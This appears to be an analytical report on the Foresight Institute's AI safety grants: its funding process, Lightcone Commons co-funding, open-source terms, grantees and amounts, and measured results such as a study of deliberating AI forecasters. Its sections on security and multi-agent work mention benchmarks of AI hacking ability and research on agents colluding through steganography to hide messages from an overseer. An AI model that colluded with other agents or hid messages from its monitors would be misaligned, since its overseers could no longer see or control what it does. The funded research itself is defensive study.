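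Other funders plan to move faster with larger sums. The Astralis Foundation expected to reply to applicants within four weeks and reach a final decision within eight. Foresight has reasons to take longer. A single deadline lets it compare proposals side by side, and it now needs advisors for subjects as different as insurance and nanotechnology. It also had only six employees in 2024.

These reasons are stronger for a large grant than for a small one. If a speculative project needs only $30,000, an extra month of review is unlikely to improve the decision enough to justify the delay. By its own reasoning about timelines, Foresight should bring back a fast route for small requests.

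### Lightcone Commons

Applicants can now let Foresight pass their proposals to Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced the platform and explained how it works. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong.

The platform recruits evaluators, who rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can rank projects too, or direct their money through evaluators they trust. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor has $3 million and wants a project to receive up to $80,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $100,000. The first donor pays $60,000 of the first $80,000 and the second pays $20,000. The second donor alone pays the last $20,000. No donor can block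 another's grant. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money that donors direct through them, and the platform normally charges a further 3 per cent.

This could help people like the 12 Foresight turned down in its first round for lack of money. Habryka expected donors to give between $15 million and $25 million in the platform's first round, at least five times what Foresight planned to give in a year. That round closed to applications in August. The platform's next decisions are due around 23 January 2027, close to when Foresight expects to make its own. An applicant who agrees to sharing may therefore be considered for other funding without a longer wait, as long as Foresight forwards the proposal in time. But Foresight forwards only the applications it selects, so the option may do little for people whose work its staff have underrated.

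It may also bring in fewer new donors than it seems. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two largest named donors in the platform's first round, already support Foresight through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The platform mainly adds new evaluators, who may like a project that Foresight's advisors did not. In exchange, applicants give up some privacy, because every participating donor can read every application on the platform. A team that has found a weakness in widely used software may not want to share its proposal.

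### Open source and security research

The new open-source requirement is a harder problem for such a team. Under the earlier terms, the team could have given specific reasons for keeping its work closed.

There is a good case for the rule because it lets other researchers check the work and build on it, and it prevents a company that accepts charitable money from keeping the results to itself. Openness often helps security too. A well-designed encryption system stays safe even when attackers know exactly how it works, and outsiders who study it may find mistakes its designers missed.

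That argument applies much better to defences than to lists of unrepaired weaknesses. If a grantee's AI finds a flaw in the software that runs power stations, publishing the result at once would help attackers until the operators had installed a fix. Security researchers commonly tell the software's makers first and publish later, but the October terms mention neither a delay nor an exemption. Publishing the tool that found the flaw is riskier still, because anyone could use it to find new ones. Brain emulation projects that record from human volunteers may face a separate difficulty, because the volunteers might not want their data made public.

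Fewer projects will run into this than in 2025, because security no longer has its own area in the call. Foresight may also make exceptions on request, but careful applicants cannot count on an exception that is not in the rules, and some may seek funding elsewhere. Foresight could keep most of the benefits of openness by letting grantees withhold dangerous findings until a fix is in place and deciding case by case whether to release the tools.

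## Who has been funded and what came of it

### Names and amounts

The Foresight Institute names many of the people it has funded but doesn't say how much it gave them. Its programme page lists 30 earlier grantees, 18 of whom work at universities or research institutes. These 18 include the neuroscientists Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording, the computer security researcher Dawn Song, and Gernot Heiser, one of the creators of the seL4 kernel. Most of the others work at nonprofits, such as FAR AI (which does safety research), MATS Research (which trains safety researchers) and E11 Bio (which develops ways to map whole mammalian brains). The list also includes the forecasting platform Metaculus, Mark Miller of the software company Agoric, and Lisa Thiergart's Security Level 5 Task Force, which works to protect AI systems from the most capable state hackers.

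Some of the 30 grants were probably not for AI safety. The list includes the Longevity Biotech Fellowship and a member of a chemistry group in Glasgow. In 2025 Foresight ran a separate scheme for longevity and nanotechnology, with grants of roughly $10,000 each, and the current page seems to mix those recipients with the AI safety ones.

The page also lists six people funded since the Nodes replaced the old programme: Jeremy Leitz, Sagar Khavnekar, Richard Csaky, Patricia Craja, Julian Fleck and Jasmine Li. The Nodes opened only in April 2026, so it is early to expect results.

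The Foresight Institute's current grantee page lists only some of the recipients and leads with well-known professors. An older list, still online in November 2025, names 17 grantees, only four of whom are on the current page. The missing 13 include an independent researcher and several small organisations, so the current page makes the programme look more academic and more cautious than it has been. Together with Foresight's newsletters, the two lists name more than 50 recipients.

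Grant amounts are public only for organisations in the United States. The table shows every grant to those organisations on Foresight's 2024 tax return, as copied by Siviq, beside the people Foresight has listed at each one.

| Recipient | Amount in 2024 | Grantees Foresight lists there |
|---|---|---|
| Empiriqal | $145,419 | — |
| FAR AI | $107,110 | Adam Gleave |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 | Konrad Kording, Eva Dyer |
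| Midfield Security | $90,000 | — |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 | Jonas Emanuel Müller |
| MATS Research | $70,000 | MATS itself, Kola Ayonrinde |
| Ashgro | $59,200 | — |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 | Leonardo Christov-Moore |
| Neurotrust | $50,000 | PK Douglas |
| Open Collective Foundation | $20,000 | — |
| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | $10,000 | — |

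The last two are the "general purpose" payments, and Foresight gave no reason on its return for paying the church. The other nine are research grants and average about $83,000, nearly double the $44,000 average of the programme's first ten grants. That may be because Foresight had more to give, or because organisations receive more than individuals do. Most recipients are nonprofits, but one is a university and two are limited companies, Midfield Security and Neurotrust.

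Matching these payments to projects takes some guesswork. Foresight did not label the grants by programme, so a few may have nothing to do with AI. Neither of its lists includes Empiriqal, the largest recipient, though the money may have paid for a project that Foresight lists under a researcher's name. Ashgro handles money for projects that have no legal entity of their own, so the return does not show who finally received its grant. Another 47 per cent of the year's grants went to individuals or recipients abroad, whom the return does not name.

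### Forecasting: a grant with a measured result

The clearest link between a grant and a result is in forecasting. In March 2025 the Foresight Institute announced a grant to Paul Schneider of PRIORB, in Bochum, Germany, to test whether AI models forecast better after discussing a question, as teams of human experts often do. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) reported the results nine months later.

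Schneider and Schramm used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, all settled by the time of the analysis. The models worked in groups of three. Each model first answered a question separately and gave its reasons, then read all three answers, criticised the reasoning and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three probabilities. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm also prepared three pieces of background information for each question, and gave either all three to every model or a different one to each.

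They scored the forecasts by log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the true outcome 80 per cent scores 0.22, one who gave it 50 per cent scores 0.69, and one who gave it 10 per cent scores 2.30. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | Change | p-value |
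|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Each has a different piece | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | All have everything | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | Each has a different piece | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | All have everything | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Discussion improved the forecasts of mixed groups of models by about 4 per cent. Their error score fell from 0.501 to 0.481, which is comparable to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6 to 61.8 per cent. Groups made up of copies of one model did not improve and may have got slightly worse. Schneider and Schramm suggest that identical models share the same errors, so consulting a copy adds little. If that is right, it strengthens the case against letting copies of one model monitor one another.

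The result is fragile, though. Only one of the four comparisons was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, with a p-value of 0.017, and Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for having made four. A standard correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and the result would no longer be significant. They also give the number of same-model groups as 202 in one place and 606 in another, and their test statistics fit 202. They had expected discussion to help mainly by pooling facts, but they could not test this explanation because the background information did not significantly improve forecasts even before discussion. They describe deliberation as "an incremental optimisation" and think the quality of the underlying model matters more.

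Foresight's money was probably decisive, since Schneider and Schramm name no other funder. The project suited a small grant because it needed only access to commercial models and some months of two people's time, and a clear negative answer would also have been useful. Later research has taken the question closer to AI safety. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) covers forecasting but also has groups of models judge whether an AI agent is secretly pursuing a malicious goal.

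The study cost little partly because others had paid for the groundwork. Its questions came from Metaculus, and so did the prompt that Schneider and Schramm adapted. Foresight also funded Benjamin Wilson at Metaculus to develop an open-source forecasting bot and research tools that other developers could build on. That money may have made the bot possible, but Foresight is a minor supporter of the platform, which would exist without its help. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $2.75 million for the platform's development and, in a separate grant, $532,400 for tournaments that compare language models with people.

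Foresight added to the computing budget of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on safety projects for a few months. The money was for Lovkush Agarwal and others to try to automate parts of safety research, such as improving ideas and writing code. AI Safety Camp reports that projects in its January to April 2025 edition led to published papers, further grants and new careers in the field. Foresight can take credit for very little of this, because most of those projects had nothing to do with automation, and at least one aimed to build a campaign to pause AI.

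The Foresight Institute also funded Adam Binksmith's AI Village in 2025. The project gives leading AI agents virtual computers, a shared chat and a loosely defined aim, and lets the public watch and talk to them for long periods. The institute wrote that the purpose was to make what AI can and can't do "legible and emotionally salient" to a broad audience. Visitor numbers would only partly measure its success. A better test would be to have viewers predict what agents can do, before and after watching.

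### Brain mapping and emulation

The neurotechnology grants pay mostly for laboratory methods. Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota and Ed Boyden of MIT proposed silicon nanoparticles that would make living brain tissue more transparent. Tissue scatters light, so microscope images become blurrier with depth. If the particles work and do no harm, researchers could record from deeper cells in living animals, which would ease the shortage of data for brain emulation. The method would also be useful for neuroscience unrelated to AI.

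Two grants went to Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate brains. Richie Kohman's grant was for a standard way of preparing a whole mammalian brain so that light microscopes can map its connections. Philip Shiu's addresses a basic assumption behind emulation, that what a piece of brain does can be predicted from its structure. Shiu planned to grow "microislands" of about 25 mammalian neurons in a dish, record their activity, and then map their connections and the positions of their proteins. With both kinds of data for the same cells, the team could try to predict the activity from the structure.

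The experiment is well chosen because a failure would cost little and still be informative. If nobody can predict what 25 neurons will do from a detailed map of them, a map of the human brain's 86 billion will not be enough either. Success would prove less, because neurons in a dish wire themselves up without a body or senses, and a method that works on them might not carry over to a real brain. The project also fits Foresight's horizon of one to three years.

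Another grantee from Eon Systems, Max Schons, later co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation. The older grantee list doesn't include the purpose of Schons's grant, so it is unclear how much credit Foresight should get for the report. PK Douglas received a grant for a computing model based on the small circuits that repeat across the cortex. This is closer to building a new kind of AI than to copying a particular brain, and it is harder to see how it would make AI safer.

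### Security

Foresight's older security grants went more to finding weaknesses than to building secure systems. Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich set out to define proper threat models for cryptographic protections of AI, such as watermarks that show where a model or its output came from. A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows and can do, and without one, a claim that a scheme is secure has no definite meaning. According to the Foresight Institute, the group expected to find new attacks on many existing schemes in the process.

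Another project was to measure how well language models can hack, using capture-the-flag exercises. In these, a tester hides a piece of text inside a computer system and the model has to break in to find it. The effects of each action would persist, as they do on a real machine, so the model would have to plan several steps. Apart Research, a safety research group on Foresight's older list, later released such a test. Esben Kran introduced it as the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark and said it was meant to improve on the coverage and clarity of earlier benchmarks. This is probably the funded project, since the subject matches.

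In 2025 Foresight funded Dawn Song's proposal for a harder version of the same measurement, a large benchmark of whether leading AI systems can find and exploit flaws in real software. Tests of wider cyber risks would follow. Real programs are larger and messier than exercises written by a tester, which have a known solution, so a good score on real programs is much better evidence of danger. But such a benchmark can also help someone train a model that is better at attacking software.

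The grant with the most direct link to government went to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying data and AI models without their owners having to hand them over. It supported OpenMined's work with the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, on infrastructure for safety research across companies, research groups and governments. The two had already signed an agreement and announced the partnership, so the project had a user before Foresight funded it. This made the grant less adventurous than most of Foresight's, but more likely to lead to something people use.

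### Many agents

Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford wrote *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a review that classifies the threats that arise when AI agents interact. One of these threats, which Schroeder de Witt had earlier studied with colleagues, is collusion by steganography. Agents can hide messages in text that looks ordinary, so a person who reads everything they exchange may still miss the collusion. Foresight also funded Chandler Smith of the Cooperative AI Foundation to test how far agents can collude this way while an overseer monitors them.

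The Foresight Institute reported the review in June 2025 and shared an invitation to help with the next version. Schroeder de Witt has kept it up to date, and its references now include work from 2026. Foresight was one of several supporters. An earlier grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation let an Oxford laboratory hire Schroeder de Witt as its first postdoctoral researcher, and that grant probably did more for Schroeder de Witt's career than Foresight's support did.

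Keenan Pepper's "Embedded Agency Playgrounds" is a more speculative grant. An embedded agent's reasoning takes place inside the environment it acts on, like a program that can edit the file holding its instructions. Such an agent could change how it thinks, and others could tamper with its thinking. In the Foresight Institute's summary of the proposal, Pepper argues that advanced AI will end up in this position because access to its own workings would help with many goals, and that it would be safer to encounter the problems first in small, mathematically simple worlds. There is a gap to fill, since theorists have written about embedded agency for years but there have been few experiments. However, lessons from a toy world may not hold for a large model.

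Other grants in this area went to quite different things:

- Richard Mallah proposed a neutral platform on which agents with different owners would run. It would detect when their plans clash and settle the dispute, so the owners would need to trust only the platform and not one another.
- Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu study value lock-in, the danger that AI freezes today's moral mistakes in place by feeding people's views back to them. They had already collected evidence when Foresight funded them, and the grant was for testing a remedy.
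- Convergence Analysis probably received its money for the web application behind *Intelligence Rising*, a workshop in which officials and company staff play through possible futures of AI.

A small early grant paid for a workshop on boundaries between agents, and Foresight later made that topic central to its October 2026 call on coordination. This suggests that Foresight uses small grants partly to find out what to ask for next, though Andrew Critch's writing may explain the choice of topic better than the workshop does.

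### Ties between Foresight and its grantees

Many grantees have taken part in Foresight's events. Douglas, Kohman, Schons and Csaky are listed as participants in its *Neurotechnology Workshop*. Foresight's *Neurotechnology* page includes recorded talks by Csaky, Shiu and another grantee, Talmo Pereira. Fleck spoke at the *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* in 2026, and Pepper presented the idea of sandboxes for embedded agents at a Foresight workshop.

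Most of this is not a sign of favouritism. Foresight expects grantees to come to its events, so some of them attended because they had a grant. In other cases, the event itself openly offered a chance at funding. Groups at the 2025 neurotechnology workshop could propose projects for funding, and three participants in a longevity workshop won $10,000 to build an AI model of how cells develop. Watching people work for two days may be a better way to choose among small, unusual projects than reading applications. But it favours people Foresight has already invited over unknown researchers with equally good ideas, who can only apply in writing.

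Two grantees have business ties to Foresight that deserve more attention. Mark Miller, a grantee, works at Agoric, which was one of two sponsors of the Norm Hardy Prize when Foresight announced it. The Longevity Biotech Fellowship, another grantee, organised the longevity workshop with Foresight and a third group. The sums may be small, and fields as narrow as secure operating systems and longevity research have few qualified people who do not know Foresight. Foresight's conflict-of-interest policy, as its 2024 return describes it, requires officers and directors to disclose a financial interest to whoever is considering the transaction. There is no public account of how Foresight handled either grant, though it could give one in a sentence beside each grantee's name.

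### Whether anyone has measured the effect

The Foresight Institute has not published the evaluation it planned in its Manifund appeal. Instead, it publishes announcements of new grants, which describe intentions, and occasional news from people in its network. In March 2025, it reported that participants had rated Abhinav Singh's AI security workshop 4.65 out of 5. Foresight had funded AI security training, probably Singh's. The rating shows that participants liked the workshop, but it doesn't measure whether their employers' systems became safer.

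The Cooperative AI Foundation, though also a small funder, reports on its grants in more detail than Foresight does. It lists each grant's recipient, amount, dates and selected outputs. For instance, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT received $134,175 in 2023–2024 for a contest in which AI agents had to cooperate. Foresight already collects progress reports from its grantees, so it has done most of the work needed to compile a similar list. It could leave out projects whose leaders want privacy.

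The appeal named two ways the programme was most likely to fail. A list of outputs would help assess only one of them, which is that projects might turn out worse than expected or miss their milestones. Foresight could check this now for its 2023 and 2024 grants by counting how many delivered what they promised. A miss would not always mean the grant was a mistake, because a funder that asks for speculative work and sees every project succeed has been choosing safe ones.

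The other danger, that the chosen areas would not matter for AI safety, is much harder to check. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million for alignment projects at FAR AI, more than 20 times what Foresight gave the organisation in 2024, so no one could say how much of FAR AI's later influence came from Foresight's money. The PRIORB study avoids that problem because Foresight seems to have paid for all of it. The study met its goal within a year, but its effect on safety still depends on whether someone making a decision about AI uses the slightly better forecasts, and a grantee's progress report would not normally cover that.
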